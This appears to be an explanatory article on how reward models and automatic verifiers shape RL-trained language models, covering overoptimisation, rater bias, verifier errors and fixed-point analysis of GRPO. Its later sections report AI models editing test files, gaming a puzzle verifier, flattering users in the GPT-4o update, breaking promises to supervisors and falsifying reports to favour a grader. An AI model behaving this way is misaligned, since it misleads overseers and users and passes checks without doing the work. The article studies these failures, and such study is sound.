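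A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues first tested reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model selects one. With 16 responses, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results across 113 reward models. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy's average score across nine tasks rose from 54 to about 60 with any reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, as long as it suited the policy. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

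In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since a benchmark stands in for the quality of the trained policy, which stands in for what people want.

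### What a single score loses

Bradley and Terry's formula treats disagreement between raters as random variation around one underlying score. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements in existing datasets had identifiable causes, such as a vague prompt or different tastes in style. Standard reward models failed to account for these differences.

Suppose 60 percent of people want short answers and 40 percent want detailed ones. A reward model fitted to their choices will score a short answer higher than a detailed one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60 percent of the time. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for two kinds of answer and the second might need only one.

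Training can then greatly exaggerate a modest majority preference. Under the objective from section 1, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If short and detailed answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy gives short answers 60 percent of the time, the same as their share of the vote. At β = 0.1, a more typical penalty weight, it gives short answers 98 percent of the time, so the 40 percent of people who wanted detail almost never get it.

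Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. If three raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences, and the best fit gives every answer the same score, as if nobody had a preference. Lambert connects this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Lambert adds that people's preferences also change over time and with the way a question is framed.

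One response is to predict what each user wants instead of what people want on average, but current models don't do this reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user. The strongest frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 percent in every area. Larger models weren't always better, as InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three areas.

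### Optimising an imperfect score

A reward model error that hardly affects a benchmark score can matter a great deal in training, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

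Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They generated 100,000 comparisons from those scores and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate them. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

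At first both scores rose. After a while the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fit the gold score R, measured relative to the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a represents the initial gain and b the damage from errors in the proxy, with different values for each method. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 3, the best of about 22,000 responses, the score is 0.75. At d = 4, the policy is no better than it was at the start. The formula for reinforcement learning has a similar shape, but it takes a larger KL divergence to reach the peak and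 to fall from it.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 responses and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

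Random error explains only part of the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then favours good responses and lucky ones equally, so the gold score still rises, by an average of 1 point for every 2 points gained in the proxy score. The gold score would fall only if the proxy were more seriously wrong about the unusual responses that heavy optimisation finds.

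Later work supports the general shape of these curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, they found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

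Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random responses will be about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and the data can't identify anything better. By this calculation, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2, so buying 500 times as many labels raises the limit by less than 40 percent. Letting the policy drift further than the data can support risks over-optimisation, so the allowed drift should increase only with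 the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the data closely and still held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, but under either version each extra label helps less than the one before. Both this experiment and Gao's used a model in place of human raters, so the exact numbers may differ for human feedback. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

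### Length, flattery and the GPT-4o update

Some of the errors that optimisation exploits come from the raters. Lambert lists several rater biases, including favouring long answers, attractive formatting, a strong opening and agreement with the user's opinions. Raters often don't notice these biases, and instructions rarely cover all of them. The reward model learns them, and the policy then learns to produce answers that appeal to them.

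Results on the benchmark RM-Bench show how strongly style can affect reward models. Each model has to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, and in the hard version the incorrect one has the more impressive style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 92.1 percent when style favoured the correct response and 54.0 percent when it favoured the incorrect one. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 88.9 to 42.1 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

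Correcting for one bias may not be enough. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was biased towards agreeing with users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

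OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment testing each change separately.

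OpenAI's usual checks also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. The trial used signals such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it had some of the same weaknesses as the new reward. A measure that shares the reward's bias will score over-optimisation as an improvement.

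In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An answer can please someone in the moment but serve them badly over weeks or months. OpenAI also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that no single default personality could suit them all. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead OpenAI's InstructGPT project, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all and added: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

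According to OpenAI, another reward signal had been limiting the flattery, so the case doesn't show that every reward model makes a policy flatter its users. The weight given to each signal and the kind of feedback behind it can matter as much as the accuracy of any single reward model.

### Better data and smaller models

Reward models have improved since InstructGPT, and they don't have to be large. The eight models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and all were trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Across seven benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, while INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, averaged 73.8 with about 40 times as many parameters. The best Skywork model trained only on the main dataset has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8.

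Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit the data. People and language models first worked together on about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, the team looked for pairs similar to those the reward model had misjudged and had them labelled next. Language models and the reward models from this stage then filtered tens of millions more pairs without human help. In a test on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, but 290,000 of the carefully chosen pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model.

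These results weaken the objection about cost, since a modest amount of careful human work can guide a very large amount of automatic labelling, and a small reward model takes little compute to run. They also weaken the objection about style, since the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5 percent on the hard version of RM-Bench, 32 points more than INF-ORM.

The smallest models still have clear weaknesses. On RewardBench 2, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 68.3, while INF-ORM scored 76.5. The smaller model trailed by 8 points on factual accuracy and by 37 on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On those questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. A policy trained on the smaller model's scores could learn to repeat one acceptable answer, or to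 state something false in a way that people tend to like.

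## What goes wrong when an automatic check is the reward?

A program that compares two numbers doesn't give higher scores to long or flattering answers, so training on verifiable rewards avoids some of the errors that reward models pick up from raters. But a verifier applies only the test that someone wrote, and a model can sometimes pass that test without doing the task.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts a verifier's mistakes into false positives, where a wrong solution passes, and false negatives, where a correct solution fails.

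Checking maths answers against a key is prone to false negatives. If the stored answer is 3/4 and the model writes 0.75, a checker that compares the two as text scores the response 0. A better checker converts both to numbers first, but it may still fail on "three quarters". A language model used as the checker would recognise most equivalent forms, though it might also accept a wrong answer that looks right. Answer keys allow some false positives too, because only the final answer is checked, not the reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a method that almost never works.

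In coding, false positives often come from weak tests. Suppose a developer asks for a function that identifies prime numbers and tests it on 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. A program that accepts 2 and every odd number passes all six tests but also counts 9 as prime. More tests would catch this, but tests that check for details not specified in the task create false negatives.

Measured error rates are easy to misread. Qian's audit of computer-use benchmarks found that about 15 percent of "fail" verdicts were wrong, but the share of correct solutions rejected can be much higher. Suppose a verifier correctly passes 20 of 100 attempts and fails the other 80, 12 of them wrongly. It has rejected 12 of the 32 correct solutions, or 38 percent.

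### Random errors and repeatable ones

The effect on training depends on whether the errors are random. Let a be the chance that a wrong attempt passes and b the chance that a correct one fails. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its measured pass rate is

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose a check gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that it passes wrong attempts at rate a and fails correct ones at rate b. Correct attempts then get an average reward of 1 − b and wrong ones get a, a difference of 1 − a − b. As long as this difference is above zero and the errors are random, training still favours correct attempts, but less strongly than with a perfect check. With both error rates at 10 percent, the difference falls from 1 to 0.8.

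Random false positives do more damage on hard problems. With the same error rates, 90 percent of the attempts that pass are correct when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 8 percent are correct when it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts. Correct attempts still score higher on average, but training needs far more attempts before this difference outweighs the noise.

Repeatable errors are worse, because training can find and exploit them. Suppose a policy solves a difficult coding problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and in another 10 it edits the test file so that everything passes. Both score 1, so the best policy under the KL penalty makes both more likely relative to failed attempts by the same factor, e<sup>1/β</sup>. At β = 0.1, that policy edits the tests 90.5 percent of the time and solves the problem 9 percent of the time. The training log shows this as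 a large improvement, with the pass rate rising from 1.1 to 99.6 percent.

On an easier problem that the policy already solves 20 percent of the time, the same trick would make up only about 5 percent of the final attempts. Cheating therefore comes to dominate on problems where the policy initially cheats more often than it succeeds honestly. This calculation treats each problem separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a trick learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

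False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, are often less serious if they are consistent. A model whose checker accepts 3/4 but not 0.75 will learn to write fractions. But if the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem.

A rising score on a separate benchmark doesn't prove the check was sound. Some Qwen models have improved at maths almost as much from rewards unrelated to correctness as from correct answer keys, though Llama and OLMo 2 models improved very little from the unrelated rewards.

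*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) documents a repeatable error in logic puzzles where the model must work out a general rule, such as "red shapes belong to the group", from examples. The verifier checks only whether the model's answer puts each example in the right group, so a list of the examples with their correct labels also passes. Models trained with RLVR systematically stopped looking for rules and produced such lists, which are useless for new examples.

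### An expert-reviewed test suite that still failed

Careful human review doesn't remove all these errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model is given the code and a description of an issue, and its solution must pass all the hidden tests, which are based on the original human fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three people checking each problem independently.

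OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. It covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5 percent).** These demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed before the test could run.
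- **Tests that were too wide (18.8 percent).** These checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- **Other problems (5.1 percent).**

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16 percent of the full benchmark is flawed. The review also provides little evidence about false positives, because tests that accept wrong code would mostly belong to problems that o3 appeared to solve, and OpenAI didn't review those.

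Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software project the task came from. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks, which means the models had seen them in training.

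Training tasks built from old code changes and their tests can have the same flaws as the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. If a task's tests are too narrow, most attempts would fail, and the few that passed would be rewarded for a lucky guess or for remembering the original change.

### Code that works but shouldn't be merged

Even perfect tests would measure only part of what programmers want. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on coding benchmarks often wrote changes that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept. FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues' own benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project.

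The first version, released in June 2026, contains 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write them and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, while a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail if they detect the problem.

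One task asks for a new function that handles all of a program's warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer required this to be fixed before the code could be accepted.

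To find grading errors, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one. Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Elsewhere in the announcement, they give the same figure for both false positives and false negatives, so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to false negatives.

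Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code, and its standards for correctness and design are stricter.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
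| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores were within 8 points of one another on the old version, but they range over almost 22 points on the new one. The larger tasks probably explain some of the drop, so not all of it reflects code quality.

Scores on other coding tests don't reliably predict these results. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 scores 59.7 percent on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, ahead of Cognition's SWE-2.1 at 50.0 percent. But on FrontierCode 2.0, Kimi K3.1 scores 19.9 percent and SWE-2.1 scores 41.3 percent. Cognition makes both SWE-2.1 and FrontierCode, so its model may suit the benchmark unusually well.

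Reinforcement learning can raise these low scores, however. Cognition trained both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning alone, and SWE-2 scored 24.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 while SWE-2.1 scored 41.3 percent. A reward can cover more than whether the code runs, but someone has to decide what else matters and find a way to score it.

### Habits that spread along with success

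A pass-or-fail reward applies to the whole attempt, so it can reinforce habits that did nothing to earn it. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 describes the same process in evolution. Let z be how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and w the weight that training gives to that attempt. The change in the average trait is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

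The first term, selection, is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to receive more weight. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself from one version of the model to the next.

Suppose a model edits the tests in 10 percent of its attempts. Of these attempts, 90 percent pass, compared with 30 percent of the others, so the overall pass rate is 36 percent. If the next version copied only the passing attempts, it would edit the tests in 25 percent of its attempts (9 out of every 36). The equation gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.054, and dividing it by 0.36 gives an increase of 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. If the attempts that edit tests also tend to contain sloppy comments, those comments will become more common too, although they earn no reward.

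*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea inside a network by training a model with GRPO on the maths problems in GSM8K and tracking three features of its internal activity. At the start of training, one feature correlated positively with reward, one correlated negatively, and one was neutral. Over 20 steps, a feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction it moved, but not with how far it moved or by what path. Correlations can also change during training, so the starting value is only a rough guide.

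In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework is meant to help developers find out why a bad trait is spreading and address the cause. For example, if editing the tests earns reward directly, they can protect the test files. If a bad habit merely accompanies success, better tests may not help, and developers need to penalise the habit or break its connection to success.

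Traits that don't affect the reward can also change, because the reward doesn't keep them fixed. An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR allows the language of a model's reasoning to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that the starting model couldn't already produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. Developers who want people to be able to read a model's reasoning may therefore have to accept lower performance on the hardest tasks.

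### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this when they rewarded a model for exploits in the company's real training environments, and reported it in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

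One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model may still learn the exploit, but using it no longer goes against the developers' instructions. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the method reduces the problem but can still leave unwanted behaviour in other situations.

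*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports similar effects outside Anthropic. One set-up used prompts and another fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, and both then trained the models with DAPO. The set-up with prompts produced the most extreme individual examples of misalignment, but some runs with synthetic documents had higher overall rates. A 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo family was among the most misaligned.

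The experiments also showed more misalignment when the model discussed the exploit in its written reasoning. If that pattern holds elsewhere, what a model learns from a flawed check may depend partly on how it understands its cheating as well as how often it cheats.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

Beyond individual exploits, a model could also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

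The researchers therefore created a disagreement. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If f is the use of double quotation marks, and R is how often the code has that feature, the measure is

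$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other doesn't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{other wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

The logit of a rate R is log(R/(1 − R)), which lets us compare changes near 0 or 100 percent with changes in the middle. A positive result means the model's behaviour favours the grader.

Both parts of this design matter. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference, and the models assumed that everyone else agreed, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to help the user. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have caused another problem, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test and choose what they think the tester wants to see.

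Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which had initially leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the grader wasn't involved, the balance between the other authorities changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four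 main sets of tasks, but the evidence from the other two was mixed.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
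|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewards honesty almost eliminated the deception. The late model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected to score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

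Flawed checks seem to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Redwood Research had used RLVR to train two models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On a choice between two ways of building lists in code, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

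The findings about o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. But other models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of attention to a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

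A model may side with the grader without valuing reward above everything else. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, but expects further training of this kind to make capable models care at least partly about whatever the training rewards. The contrastive test can't settle this dispute because it measures whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour, not why.

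### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study, made during a course in AI safety research, in which the effect didn't appear. The attempt used Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, because Ai2 had published versions from before and after RLVR.

The answer to the title's question is "No", but a negative result with this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work properly. In their own experiments, models that could recall the invented facts when asked didn't always use them while coding.

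The two models also had different training. The o3 checkpoints came from a commercial developer's capabilities run, whereas Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs before RLVR. Another possible reason for the different results is the variety of tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out rare. A habit such as checking for an empty list helps with only some tasks, but working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. If o3 trained on a wider range of tasks than Olmo 3, the mathematical model would predict the difference between the two studies, though neither study tested this.

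An Olmo model became misaligned in the reward-hacking experiments outside Anthropic, so the result doesn't show that Olmo models are immune to misalignment. That model had learned to cheat, which may matter more than the amount of RLVR.

RLVR has also made Olmo 3 remark more often that it might be taking a test. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* found that such remarks were rare during pretraining, increased with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after training on preference pairs, and increased again with RLVR. They roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 reasoning models, which differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever grades it. But it does mean Olmo's behaviour on a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

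## Does training on a pass-or-fail reward settle at a fixed point?

If a developer keeps training a model against the same check, its pass rate might rise and level off, or rise and then fall. In March 2025, Mroueh derived a formula for how the pass rate changes under an idealised version of GRPO. Under certain conditions, the pass rate approaches a fixed point, a value that another round of training leaves unchanged.

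The rule "halve the number and add 3" has a fixed point at 6, because applying it to 6 gives 6 again. Repeating it from 10 gives 8, 7, 6.5 and so on, getting ever closer to 6. The rule "double the number and subtract 6" also has a fixed point at 6, but repeating it from 7 gives 8, 10, 14 and so on, moving further away. A fixed point can therefore exist even if no nearby starting number leads to it.

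### From advantages to a pass rate

Mroueh follows one problem through a series of rounds. In each round the current policy attempts the problem, GRPO turns the results into advantages, and an optimiser finds the best new policy for those advantages under the KL penalty. The new policy then starts the next round.

Let p be the current policy's chance of passing. The rewards are 1s and 0s, so their mean is p and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's formula for the advantage becomes

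$$A_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=\frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If the policy passes 20 percent of the time, a pass gets +2 and a failure gets −0.5, a gap of 2.5. For a pass rate p, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when the policy passes half the time and becomes very large as p nears 0 or 1.

The next step is to find the best policy under the KL penalty. Suppose each response y has a score s(y), and consider the policy

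$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rearranges the training objective to show that no other policy does as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The left side is the objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence from π* is zero for π* and positive for every other policy. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π*.

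In GRPO the score is the advantage. Every passing response has its reference probability multiplied by the same number, and every failing response by a smaller one. Dividing the total probability of passing by the total probability of failing removes Z and gives the odds of a pass after round n:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

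Here p<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy's pass rate. Solving for p<sub>n</sub>, and adding the tiny constant ε that stops GRPO from dividing by zero, gives Mroueh's recursion:

$$p_n=h(p_{n-1}),\qquad h(p)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g(p)/\beta}}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g(p)/\beta}+1-p_{\text{ref}}},\qquad g(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here g(p) is the gap between the two advantages. The exponential always multiplies the reference policy's odds rather than the latest policy's, so gains don't compound from round to round. This is why the pass rate can stop short of 100 percent.

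### One run that settles and one that doesn't

The table shows two problems, with ε = 0.00001. The starting model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time.

| Round | p<sub>ref</sub> = 0.2, β = 1 | p<sub>ref</sub> = 0.001, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

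On the first problem, the odds of passing start at 0.25. The first round multiplies them by e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12, raising the pass rate to 75 percent. The policy now passes more often, so the gap between the two advantages is smaller, and the second round multiplies the original odds by only about 10. The pass rate drops slightly and settles near 68 percent.

On the second problem, the pass rate overshoots. A pass is so rare at first that its advantage is very large, and even with a heavy penalty the odds of passing grow more than 500-fold. Once the policy passes a third of the time, the next round multiplies the original odds by only 1.5, which puts the pass rate almost back where it began. The swings get smaller, but the pass rate ends up alternating between roughly 0.06 and 0.002 and never settles at the fixed point between them, which is about 0.009.

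A β of 5 is far above the 0.001 to 0.1 that developers have used, so the second case is a concern more for the mathematics than for real training runs.

### What the theorems say

Mroueh proves that if p<sub>ref</sub> lies strictly between 0 and 1, every fixed point is higher than p<sub>ref</sub>. This follows from the odds formula, which multiplies the reference odds by an exponential that is always greater than 1. For the same reason, the policy has a higher pass rate than the reference policy after every round, even when its pass rate falls from one round to the next, as in both columns of the table. If p<sub>ref</sub> is 0, the reference odds are also 0, so the pass rate stays at 0.

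Convergence is a weaker result. Mroueh proves that the pass rate approaches a fixed point p* if it starts close enough to it and if

$$\beta>\frac{p^*(1-p^*)\,|2p^*-1|}{2\,[\,p^*(1-p^*)+\varepsilon\,]^{3/2}}$$

This condition keeps the slope of h at the fixed point between −1 and 1, so each round moves a nearby value closer to that point. For the first problem, the slope is about 0.39, so each round removes about 60 percent of the remaining distance. The second problem doesn't meet the condition, because β is 5 and would have to be above 5.3.

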